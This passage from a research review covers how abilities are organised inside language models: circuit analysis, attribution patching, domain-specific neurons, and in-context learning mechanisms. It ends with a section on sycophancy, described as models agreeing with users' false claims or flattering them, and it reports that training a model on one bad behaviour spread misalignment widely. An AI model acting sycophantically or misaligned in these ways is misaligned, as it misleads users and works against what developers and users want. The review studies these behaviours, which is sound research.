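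The remaining 25% of the variance is still a lot for a single decision. It means that scores typically vary around the predicted score by half a standard deviation. A model one standard deviation above average on the factor should score .87 standard deviations above average on a typical benchmark, but it has about a 4% chance of scoring below average. When someone is choosing between two models with almost the same index, nearly all of the difference on the task they care about comes from this 25%.

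The factor also predicts less among similar models. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at .75 across all models. If a buyer considers only models whose scores on the first benchmark have half the standard deviation of the full sample, the correlation among those models is about .49. An index that clearly separates weak models from strong ones may therefore be little help in choosing among the five best for a particular job.

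The index also depends on which tests go into it. If nine of ten benchmarks consist of text, the ability to reason about pictures hardly affects the average, and the analysis will treat most of the differences in that ability as error. Even for practical forecasting, Ruan and colleagues needed more than their first component. They used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out tasks over many steps as an agent. The prediction depended mainly on programming ability, so two models with equal overall scores but different programming scores would get different forecasts.

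## Language and reasoning inside language models

If models that do well in mathematics usually do well in reading too, they may use the same parts of their networks for both, or different parts that improved together. Researchers can find out which by ablating parts of the network, but not from correlations between benchmark scores. Several groups have used ablation to test whether the distinction neuroscientists draw between knowing a language and thinking also applies to models.

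### The rules of a language and its uses

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) distinguish formal from functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules, for example that "the keys" takes "are". Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which may require reasoning logically, knowing facts, keeping track of a situation or working out what someone else thinks. They argue that the human brain has different mechanisms for the two.

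Part of the evidence that language is separate from other kinds of thinking comes from people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. They can have trouble with grammar and still compose music, solve logic puzzles and reason about other people's thoughts. The rest comes mostly from brain imaging. Researchers locate a "language network" by comparing brain activity when a person reads sentences with activity when the person reads lists of made-up words. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, review studies in which this network responds equally to grammar and word meaning, but not to mathematics, music or computer code. They add that some neuroscientists think this work relies too much on imaging, and that others reject the separation altogether. *Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on whether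 such models understand anything, describes the distinction as useful whether or not one accepts the brain evidence.

In 2023, language models wrote fluently but reasoned unreliably. Mahowald and colleagues suggested that a model that uses language as people do might need separate mechanisms for the rules of language. Developers could build these in, or training might produce them. Models have since become much better at reasoning, so researchers can check whether these separate mechanisms came with the improvement.

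### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to perform a task. In a language model, each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each word's position separately. Finding the circuit for subject-verb agreement takes roughly six steps:

1. Write pairs of inputs that differ only in what matters. "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet" with "is".
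2. Choose a score, such as the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones.
3. Run the model on both inputs and save the activation of every component.
4. Run it on the "keys" input again, but replace one component's activation with the saved value from the "key" input. If the score drops, the model was using that component to choose the verb.
5. Repeat this for every component and keep those with the largest effects.
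6. Test the result by replacing the activations of everything outside it. If the model still chooses "are", the circuit is sufficient.

Swapping a component's activations is a safer way to test its role in a task than setting them to zero. Activations are rarely zero in normal use, so zeroing them may make the model fail even if the component has nothing to do with the task.

Step 5 is slow, because a large model has more than a million neurons and each swap needs its own run. Attribution patching is a fast approximation that estimates all the effects at once:

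estimated effect = (activation on "keys" − activation on "key") × gradient

The gradient is how much the score changes when the activation changes slightly, and one backward pass computes it for every component. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 on "keys" and 0.5 on "key", a difference of 2.5, and its gradient is 0.04. Its estimated effect is 2.5 × 0.04 = 0.10. If another neuron's activation differs by 4.0 but its gradient is zero, its estimated effect is zero, because the choice of verb doesn't depend on it.

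The formula assumes that the score changes linearly with the activation. If the score has levelled off near the original activation, the gradient there will be almost zero even though a full swap would change the score. Hanna and colleagues therefore compute gradients at several points between the two inputs. Even so, the method is better at ranking components than at measuring the size of their effects.

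### Circuits for ten tasks

Hanna and colleagues searched five models for circuits made of connections between components. The models had 2 to 8 billion parameters, and none were instruction-tuned. The five formal tasks included verb agreement, forming the plural of an invented word and naming the category that roses belong to. The five functional tasks included remembering which box holds an apple, choosing a year later than 1842 and naming a country's capital. They left out social reasoning because models were generally poor at it.

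For each task, they took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least .85:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score on the altered input) ÷ (full model's score − score on the altered input)

For example, if the full model scores 0.8 on "keys" and −0.7 on "key", a circuit that scores 0.6 has a faithfulness of 1.3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.87.

They then compared circuits in two ways. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in either. Cross-task faithfulness is how well the circuit for one task performs another. The medians were:

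| | Two formal tasks | Two functional tasks | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | .15 | .11 | .11 |
| Cross-task faithfulness | .11 | .14 | .01 and .05, depending on direction |

The overlaps give little support for a single language system, because two formal tasks share hardly more connections than a formal task and a functional one. This is partly because the circuits differ in size. The verb agreement circuit has 0.71% of a model's connections on average, and a circuit for remembering the colours of objects has 3.00%, so their overlap would be only about .24 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller. But Hanna and colleagues also measured how much of one circuit another contains, and the tasks still didn't divide cleanly into formal and functional.

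The circuit for arithmetic in symbols overlapped with the formal circuits about as much as other functional circuits did. This suggests that functional and formal circuits don't overlap just because both kinds of task are written in words. Most of what all the circuits share is a backbone of feed-forward layers running through the whole model, but leaving it out lowered the median overlap only from .11 to .10.

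When Hanna and colleagues instead grouped tasks by cross-task faithfulness, that is, by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one group. The grouping was even clearer when they analysed whole components or single neurons instead of connections.

The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally. If two circuits of 100 connections share 20, their overlap is .11. If those 20 account for most of each circuit's performance, each circuit can partly perform the other's task, but if they contribute little, it can't. Cross-task faithfulness is therefore the better measure of whether two tasks depend on the same mechanism. But a typical formal circuit recovers only about a ninth (.11) of the model's performance on another formal task, so the rules of language seem to have largely separate circuits that share some components.

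### Forty-six tasks in four domains

A year later, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer division in larger models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, they tested six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, grouped into four domains that were each matched to a network in the human brain. They call one domain "formal reasoning", but its tasks are mathematics, logic and code, which belong to functional competence in the earlier terminology.

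One study applied attribution patching to neurons in the feed-forward layers and kept the top 0.1% for each task. The selected neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain, compared with 3.0% between tasks in different domains.

Then they tested whether the neurons affected accuracy. For every pair of tasks, they took the top neurons for one and swapped those neurons' activations while the model did the other. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points if the tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 if they didn't. Averaging within each model first gives drops of 23.5 and 2.7 points.

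| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss within the domain (points) | Accuracy loss in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics, logic and code | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

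The figure of 25.9 depends heavily on mathematics, logic and code, which supply 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. Nine of the 20 mathematics, logic and code tasks are arithmetic, and several of those are the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. If each domain counts equally, the average losses are 19.1 and 2.4 points, which is still a large difference. Language and mathematics form a clear double dissociation, but Plaut's network showed that this doesn't establish that they are separate modules.

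The evidence for a social domain is weak. Swapping the neurons for social tasks hurt performance on other social tasks more than on tasks from other domains, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .074). Losing social neurons also did not hurt performance on social tasks significantly more than losing neurons from other domains did (p = .146). With only nine tasks, the analysis could easily miss a real difference. The tasks also vary widely, and include judging how someone feels after winning, who is whose boss, and whether it is appropriate to open a sibling's package. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) cautions that theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel, may not be a single ability. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so the assignment to domains is partly a guess.

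Overlaps are low even within domains. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks share about 23% of their top neurons, the ones that matter most for each task. Tasks from different domains share about 6%, which is also far more than the fraction of a percent expected by chance, so the domains are not fully separate.

The large accuracy losses also depend on how Han and colleagues interfered with the neurons. Swapping an activation pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas setting a neuron to zero or to its average only removes information. In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models, swapping activations within the language domain lowered accuracy by 19.6 points, compared with 6.2 for averages and 8.5 for zeros. For physical reasoning, the losses were 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7. The division between domains appeared with all three methods. But the smaller losses suggest that a model can often still answer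 correctly without these neurons, so the comparison with patients who lost an ability is somewhat loose.

### Is it reasoning or the wording of the questions?

Physical tasks mention objects and social tasks mention people, so the neurons might reflect subject matter instead of reasoning. Han and colleagues used two controls to address this possibility.

First, they ran the same analysis on GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters. It got 77% of the language pairs right but no more than 9% in any reasoning domain, where guessing would get 25%. Its tasks also overlapped more within domains than between them, but mostly because of the language tasks. Without those, the overlap within domains was only 1.57 times the overlap between them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times for the large models on the full set of tasks. The test sentences alone therefore don't produce the division. But GPT-2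 mostly gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, and attribution patching can detect little when a model doesn't distinguish the versions. The test leaves open what would happen in a model that detected the difference in wording without reasoning about it.

For the other control, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were in wording and meaning. They then measured how well the groups matched the four domains, on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping by neurons scored .78, while the best of four similarity measures scored .39. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after correcting for any of the four measures, but the effect was much smaller with the one based on whole sentences (.14) than with the other three (.38 to .47). A better measure of meaning might reduce it further.

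A shared format may also explain some of the apparent structure. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question, which is a shared method in Campbell and Fiske's sense. Three social tasks also begin with two solved examples. If these three overlap more with the physical tasks than with the other social tasks, the format accounts for some of the structure. Researchers could test this with Han and colleagues' existing data.

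### Why the two studies differ

The overlap among language tasks is fairly similar in the two studies, at .15 in Hanna's and .10 in Han's. The overlap between language tasks and everything else differs more, at .11 in Hanna's and .01 in Han's.

The results most likely differ because the two groups counted different amounts of the network. Hanna and colleagues included enough connections to perform the task, some of which belong to general machinery that many tasks use. Han and colleagues counted only the most important neurons and didn't test whether those neurons were sufficient for the task. When they widened their selection from the top 0.05% to the top 5%, the ratio of within-domain to between-domain overlap fell from 5.4 to 1.4. Hanna and colleagues' ratio for formal tasks, 0.15 to 0.11, is also about 1.4. Some of this fall is inevitable because larger selections overlap more by chance,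 but both results would make sense if models had small groups of specialised neurons and a lot of shared machinery.

The unit of analysis probably matters less, since Hanna and colleagues also tried neurons and found low overlap everywhere, though their neuron circuits were far larger than 0.1% of the model. Hanna and colleagues also combine facts, reasoning and keeping track of a situation in their functional category, while Han and colleagues separate three kinds of reasoning and include many near-duplicate tasks. Both of Han and colleagues' choices make domains look more coherent. Finally, the newer study's models are larger and instruction-tuned. Hanna and colleagues expect instruction tuning to make little difference, but size might, because a larger network has more room for specialised neurons.

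To decide between these explanations, researchers could give the same tasks to several sizes of one model family. They would start with the top 0.05% of neurons for each task and add more until the circuit reached a faithfulness of .85, measuring overlap and cross-task faithfulness at each step. If circuits that reach this threshold can perform other tasks from their own domain but not tasks from other domains, the case for separate systems is strong. If that difference disappears as the circuits grow, the specialised neurons are only a small part of what each task needs. Tasks would have to be about as similar to each other in one domain as in another, and each domain would have to appear in several formats.

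### Methods borrowed from brain imaging

Other researchers have applied the neuroscientists' method, called a localizer, to models. A localizer is a pair of conditions that differ in one mental process. To find brain regions for theory of mind, for instance, researchers compare brain activity during stories about a person with a false belief and stories about a photograph that is out of date. As *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) explains, subtracting the activity in one condition from the activity in the other should remove what the two have in common.

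AlKhamissi and colleagues compared language models' responses to sentences and to made-up words to find "language" neurons, and setting these neurons to zero damaged performance on language tasks. Han and colleagues report that AlKhamissi's group had mixed results when it extended the method to reasoning. Hanna and colleagues doubt even the result for language. A few neurons in these models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, so a method that selects neurons by large differences is likely to pick them. Damaging such neurons ruins a model's performance in general, whether or not they are involved in language.

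A later paper by AlKhamissi and others, *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), used localizers to identify units for both mathematics and theory of mind. The units for mathematics separated the two conditions by 0.54 standard deviations, but those for theory of mind by only 0.15. If the responses are normally distributed, a randomly chosen false-belief story would produce a stronger response than a randomly chosen control only about 54% of the time. With nearly 600 units, even this small difference is statistically significant. Localizers show only that activity differs between conditions, and Han and colleagues point out that the study did not test whether the units affect behaviour.

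### Categories from inside the model

All these studies start with human categories, which may be the wrong ones for a language model. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, chose eight functions in advance and trained a classifier to find the attention heads associated with each. Two of the functions were retrieval, which means finding information in the prompt, and recall, which means remembering a fact from training. They then suppressed these heads and measured how many answers were essentially unaffected:

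| Heads suppressed | Llama3.1-8B, retrieval | Llama3.1-8B, recall | Qwen3-8B, retrieval | Qwen3-8B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85% | 84% | 75% | 54% |
| "Retrieval" | 8% | 33% | 38% | 58% |
| "Recall" | 75% | 38% | 71% | 30% |

In Qwen, suppressing the "retrieval" or "recall" heads mainly harmed the function each set is named for. In Llama, suppressing the "retrieval" heads harmed recall at least as much as suppressing the "recall" heads did. The label "retrieval" is therefore too narrow for those heads in Llama, and a boundary between functions that fits one model may not fit another.

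In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They grouped features that became active on the same examples, without telling the algorithm what those examples tested. This produced 270 groups, or "parcels", in Gemma2-2B. Matching parcels in other models behaved similarly, and changing a parcel's activity often changed the output as expected from its description.

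The map is only partly derived from the model, though. Sun and colleagues tried between 10 and 300 parcels, and 60% of the score they used to choose 270 came from judgments, mostly by a language model, of how accurate and distinct the parcels' descriptions were. The 45 capabilities they linked to the parcels came from 5,683 research papers, and the four levels above them were inspired by Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of thinking skills used in education. Suppressing the parcels linked to a capability did more harm than suppressing unrelated ones. This is good evidence for the links, but it doesn't show that there are 45 capabilities. Showing that would require checking whether some of the 45 depend on nearly the same parcels and should be merged.

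Han and colleagues' grouping of tasks has a similar limitation, because they chose the tasks to represent four domains and set the algorithm to form four groups. A stricter test would draw tasks from many sources, estimate the number of groups from the data, and check the result on new tasks and models.

The parcels can also suggest where to split a category. Sun and colleagues compared true and false answers on two sets of questions. On questions that invite common misconceptions, a parcel for identifying countries was more active during false answers, but on plain factual questions it was more active during true ones. They conclude that "hallucination" covers at least two different failures, one in checking what the model retrieves and one in coordinating the retrieval. The difference could also come from the questions, for example if the model knows more about countries than about other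 topics. But increasing or suppressing the activity of the parcels they had identified made answers more accurate on both sets, which a difference in topic would not easily explain.

Sun and colleagues also warn that, as with digit span, a task with a familiar name may require a different process in a model.

### A general principle or an echo of human text?

Han and colleagues suggest that the division between domains may be a general principle of intelligent systems, and compare it to convergent evolution, as in the wings of bats and birds. They propose that separate neurons keep different kinds of reasoning from interfering with one another, both while the model is working and while it is learning. Another explanation for specialised regions in the brain is that they save energy, because only a few neurons need to be active at a time, but language models face no such pressure in training.

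Unlike bats, which evolved flight independently of birds, language models learn from text that people wrote. People tend to write about sums, feelings and falling objects in different kinds of documents and with different words. Training could divide neurons along those lines even if other intelligent systems would divide them differently. The six models' patterns of overlap were very similar, with an average rank correlation of .70, but the models learned from much the same text, so they are not six independent cases.

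Networks that don't learn from text provide some support for a general tendency to specialise. Han and colleagues cite an image network that developed separate parts for faces and objects, and simple networks that developed specialised neurons when trained on several tasks. These results suggest that specialisation is common, but they don't show that an intelligent system has to separate social from physical reasoning, or mathematics from either.

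Researchers could test this by training small models on artificial text. In one version of the text, arithmetic and social reasoning would always appear in the same documents and use the same vocabulary, while physical reasoning would appear separately. Another version would pair the types of reasoning differently. If the boundaries between groups of neurons changed with the pairing, they would reflect the text. If arithmetic and social reasoning used separate neurons in both versions, Han and colleagues' explanation would be much more convincing.

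## In-context learning followed through training

Hanna, Han and their colleagues looked for circuits in finished models. Some developers also publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training, so researchers can watch an ability develop. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same test, which is rarely possible in studies of how executive functions differentiate in childhood. They have used checkpoints to follow in-context learning, in which examples in the prompt improve a model's answers without changing its weights.

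### Three ways to use an example

Take a prompt that consists of film reviews with labels:

"I loved it: positive. It was dull: negative. Superb acting: positive. I loved it:"

The next word should be "positive", and a model could produce it in three ways. It could copy the word that followed "I loved it:" the first time. It could recognise the task as judging sentiment, which it already learned in training, and ignore which label belongs to which review. Or it could work out the rule from the pairs of reviews and labels.

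Changing the prompt helps to separate copying, recognising the task and learning a rule from the examples. If the last review is new, there is no answer to copy directly. If the labels in the examples are random, a model can still recognise the task, but the pairs contain no rule to learn. If the labels are "7" and "3", recognising the task isn't enough, because only the pairs show which number means "positive".

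*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared correct, random and abstract labels on 16 classification datasets, using models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model was about 10 points above chance after eight examples, but accuracy hardly rose with model size or more examples. With abstract labels, accuracy rose with both, and the largest GPT-3 model needed only 16 examples to do as well as it did with correct labels.

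Recognising a task and learning one therefore seem to depend on scale in different ways. But random labels don't test recognition alone, because a model that learns well from pairs will also learn from wrong pairs. Larger models might recognise tasks better and also be misled more, which would leave their scores flat. Pan and colleagues caution that a model might solve the other condition by matching the pattern to a concept from training, which would be an advanced form of recognition.

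### Induction heads

An early account of the mechanism concerned copying. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that most in-context learning might come from attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again:

1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the next one, so the position of "Dursley" also records that "Mrs" came before it.
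2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer attends to positions that record "Mrs" as the previous token, and finds "Dursley". This is the induction head.
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" forward and makes it more likely as the next token.

This works for any two tokens, including random ones, but it can cause errors. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, models became better during training at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because they predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs".

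Olsson and colleagues did not measure in-context learning by giving models a task. They measured how much easier it is to predict a token late in a text than an early one:

token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short period of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. At a difference of 0.4, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads appeared in the same period.

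One-layer models can't form induction heads, and they showed little improvement. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models improved too and deeper models improved earlier. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning by this measure. This is good causal evidence for small models, but they had no ablations for the largest models. They acknowledged that induction heads and the improvement could have appeared together because of a common cause. For example, models might learn at that point to combine layers, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible.

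### Function-vector heads

Other researchers later found heads that seem to represent the task itself. To find one, they average a head's output over many prompts for a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Then they shuffle the answers in a new prompt, so its examples no longer show the task, and replace the head's output with the average. If the correct answer becomes more probable, the head is a function-vector head.

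Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads of each kind. In seven models the two sets had no heads in common, but the function-vector heads still tended to have higher induction scores than about 90% to 95% of all heads.

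Because of this correlation, an ablation of one kind can also damage the other. At first, removing induction heads seemed to hurt few-shot accuracy, i.e. accuracy on a new item after a few examples (here ten). When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. On token-loss difference, the order was reversed:

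| Heads removed from larger models | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction, sparing top function-vector heads | about the same as random removal | larger effect |
| Function-vector, sparing top induction heads | large drop | smaller effect |

This is close to a double dissociation, and it separates two measures that researchers had both called in-context learning. Much of the conflict with the 2022 account arises because the studies used different measures. The results also depend on model size. The two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the smallest model, and the gap between their effects on token-loss difference shrank as models grew.

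The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads on few-shot accuracy, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on few-shot tasks but selected induction heads by their attention to repeated random tokens. They reduced this advantage by selecting heads on one set of tasks and testing the ablations on another.

### Is copying a necessary first stage?

Removing a head from a finished model shows that the model depends on it at that checkpoint. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, this doesn't show that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. A model's dependence on a component can also change during training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) repeated an ablation across the checkpoints of a small network and found that first-layer heads contributed directly to its answers early in training but not at the end.

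Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also found that function-vector heads emerge later than induction heads.

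One explanation is that heads learn induction as a step towards the more complex function-vector mechanism. Another is that some heads perform both functions, and their induction scores fall as their attention spreads over more uses. Checkpoints can show that a head changed, but not that it had to learn induction first, and some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, so the heads that matter most at the end of training probably don't explain the first gains.

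*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the first stage is necessary by suppressing it. It compares a model with 1 billion parameters, trained in the usual way, with another that got no training signal from tokens it could have predicted by induction, which were 31.7% of the total. The second model was 66% less accurate at continuing repeated random sequences. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored high for attending as an induction head does, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Removing the training signal from the same number of randomly chosen tokens hardly affected copying.

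The two models then did 34 tasks that require producing something new, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo":

| | Ordinary training | Copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks, standard examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34 tasks, no example shares the answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, standard examples | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, no example shares the answer | 4.7% | 18.1% |

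Function-vector heads still developed and still mattered for these tasks, so they do not require the abrupt arrival of many induction heads. They may require a little copying, because the training reduced copying without eliminating it. However, the model could still do many of the tasks after a stricter version of the training cut copying accuracy by 89%. Accuracy was low throughout, and larger models might develop differently.

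The bottom two rows show how easily copying can be mistaken for another ability. The ordinary model seemed fairly good at sentence-level tasks, but most of its success disappeared when the answer was no longer among the examples. Token-loss difference was misleading in the other direction. It got worse during training in the model with suppressed copying, even as that model learned to do few-shot tasks.

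Even if two abilities jump together, they need not have the same cause, because a gradual process can apparently produce a sudden jump in the score. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced the training samples that helped induction heads form and found that these samples were spread evenly over training. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in the critical period.

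### An ability that fades

In-context learning can also disappear after it emerges. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth to label. Each character kept its label throughout training, and the eight labelled images always included the character shown in the ninth. A network could therefore label the ninth image using either the prompt or its memory. To test in-context learning, they randomly assigned the characters new labels, 0 and 1.

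Accuracy on this test rose and later fell, while the training loss kept improving. An earlier study with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, whereas most of these runs lasted 50 million. Accuracy fell more slowly when there were more kinds of character, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline. The result shows that in-context learning can fade with more training, but the networks and data were artificial, so it doesn't show that this happens in large language models.

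In a follow-up study of such a network, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that a two-layer network ended up with a mixed strategy. It recalled the label it had learned in training, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt. They then put the final second-layer weights into each earlier checkpoint. After the first phase of training, in-context learning rose and fell almost as before, so the change had to come from the first layer. The heads in that layer had switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one.

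The second-layer induction heads had stayed much the same but were now part of a different strategy. A researcher who looked only for those heads would have concluded that the network could still learn in context. This is probably the clearest case of checkpoints revealing something that a final score or ablation could not.

Singh and colleagues describe the two strategies as both competing and cooperating. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a simpler theory, in which a model moves towards memorising its training tasks throughout training. The incomplete memorised solution happens to approximate the general one, so the model generalises for a while. If that is right, the general ability fades without a separate mechanism displacing it.

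### Recognition and learning during training

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, gave Pan's tests to checkpoints of several language models. They looked for intervals in which accuracy with random labels rose and accuracy with abstract labels fell, or the reverse, each by more than one percentage point. Every model had such intervals, and in some models these intervals made up more than half of the total.

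If one ability produced both scores, they should mostly rise together. But the result is weak evidence for Wang and colleagues' claim that recognition and learning compete, because two unrelated scores would also move in opposite directions about half the time. The tests themselves may also produce the pattern, since a checkpoint that gets better at learning from pairs will follow random labels more readily.

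Ablation provides better evidence. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked in Llama3-8B for recognition heads, which promote the set of possible labels, and learning heads, which favour the correct label over the others. Removing the top 3% of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% and the share of valid labels by only about 10%. This is only half of a double dissociation, because an invalid label can't be correct, so removing recognition heads also lowers accuracy. The other half came from prompts with arbitrary labels, where removing the recognition heads had little effect and removing the learning heads was as harmful as before.

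This supports the division, although heads that matter only for familiar labels provide something narrower than a general ability to recognise tasks. Yang and colleagues also report that removing induction heads greatly reduces accuracy, which seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt. But many of those heads also ranked high for recognition, and removing them without sparing the overlap is like Yin and Steinhardt's first experiment, not their second.

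Models may use another set of heads for new rules. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, in which 2 + 2 is 5, and found that the heads that supply the extra 1 do not overlap with the function-vector heads.

### Whether to split in-context learning

Copying should be its own dimension because ablation separates it from few-shot accuracy in finished models, and Şahin's experiment separates the two during training. Token-loss difference should count mainly as a measure of copying, and few-shot tests should exclude examples that have the same correct answer as the test question.

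The case for splitting the rest into recognising known tasks and learning new rules is good but less secure. Evidence from model size, abstract labels and ablation suggests that the two differ, but every current test of recognition also depends on how much a model learns from the pairs. Until a test can separate them, researchers could report accuracy with ordinary and abstract labels separately, without treating the gap as a measure of recognition.

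The single label is enough to describe a way of using a model, as when a developer compares putting examples in the prompt with further training. It is also enough for choosing a model for a familiar task if the test resembles the real prompts, because how the model gets the answer matters little to the user. Someone who wants a model to apply an unfamiliar classification scheme, or who has to decide whether more training will preserve that ability, needs more than the single label.

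## Whether sycophancy and misalignment are single traits

Developers score models on abilities, such as in-context learning, and also on traits, which describe what a model tends to do. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. Misalignment is the tendency to act against what developers and users want, for example by giving harmful advice. Interventions seem to show that sycophancy is several traits and misalignment is one. Researchers have changed one sycophantic behaviour while leaving others almost unchanged, but training a model to do one bad thing has made it misbehave in many other ways.

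### What counts as sycophancy

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours that the papers call sycophantic. They asked what the model responds to, and whether it does so openly or through things like tone and omission. Many papers cover more than one behaviour:

| What the model goes along with | Papers on open forms | Papers on subtle forms |
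|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 44 | 11 |
| Opinions and values | 30 | 16 |
| The user's view of their own abilities or character | 12 | 1 |
| The user's feelings | 11 | 5 |

Most evidence about "sycophancy" is therefore evidence about agreeing with what users say, and especially with their factual errors.

Measuring a different behaviour can reverse a model's sycophancy ranking. SycEval, which tests whether models give in when a user disputes a fact, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested. ELEPHANT, which tests how models validate users in open-ended advice, ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic. Ye and colleagues think this is because the two benchmarks measure different behaviours, which is plausible. But the benchmarks also differ in format, and this could explain part of the reversal (a method effect).

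Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). While 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, a single researcher's ratings had a reliability of only .18. The average rating had a reliability of .96, but averaging across 106 raters is enough to raise .18 to .96, so the higher figure isn't evidence that the researchers agreed on the ratings.

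The low figure may exaggerate the experts' disagreement, though. Nine of the behaviours were the opposite of sycophancy, such as correcting a user's error, and Ye and colleagues reversed those ratings before their analyses. An expert who gave +3 to abandoning a correct answer and −3 to correcting errors would then have +3 for both. If Ye and colleagues calculated the reliability from the reversed ratings, as the paper's description implies, it leaves out the experts' agreement on the most obvious distinction, between sycophantic behaviours and their opposites.

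### Steering agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for divisions inside the models. They used questions that a model answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer, and defined three behaviours:

- Sycophantic agreement is repeating a user's false claim.
- Genuine agreement is repeating a user's true claim.
- Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the claim is true.

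Suppose a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks a model what it thinks. If the model replies "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5", it shows both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. If the user had said 6 and the model had agreed, that would be genuine agreement.

Vennemeyer and colleagues made such examples from arithmetic and eight sets of simple facts, such as which country a city is in. For each behaviour they computed a difference-in-means direction:

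direction = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

An activation here is the long list of numbers that represents the text at one layer of the network. If it had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) with the behaviour and (1, 1) without it, the direction would be (2, 0). To steer the model, one adds a multiple of the direction to its activations while it answers:

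new activation = old activation + strength × direction

A positive strength should make the behaviour more common, and a negative one should make it rarer.

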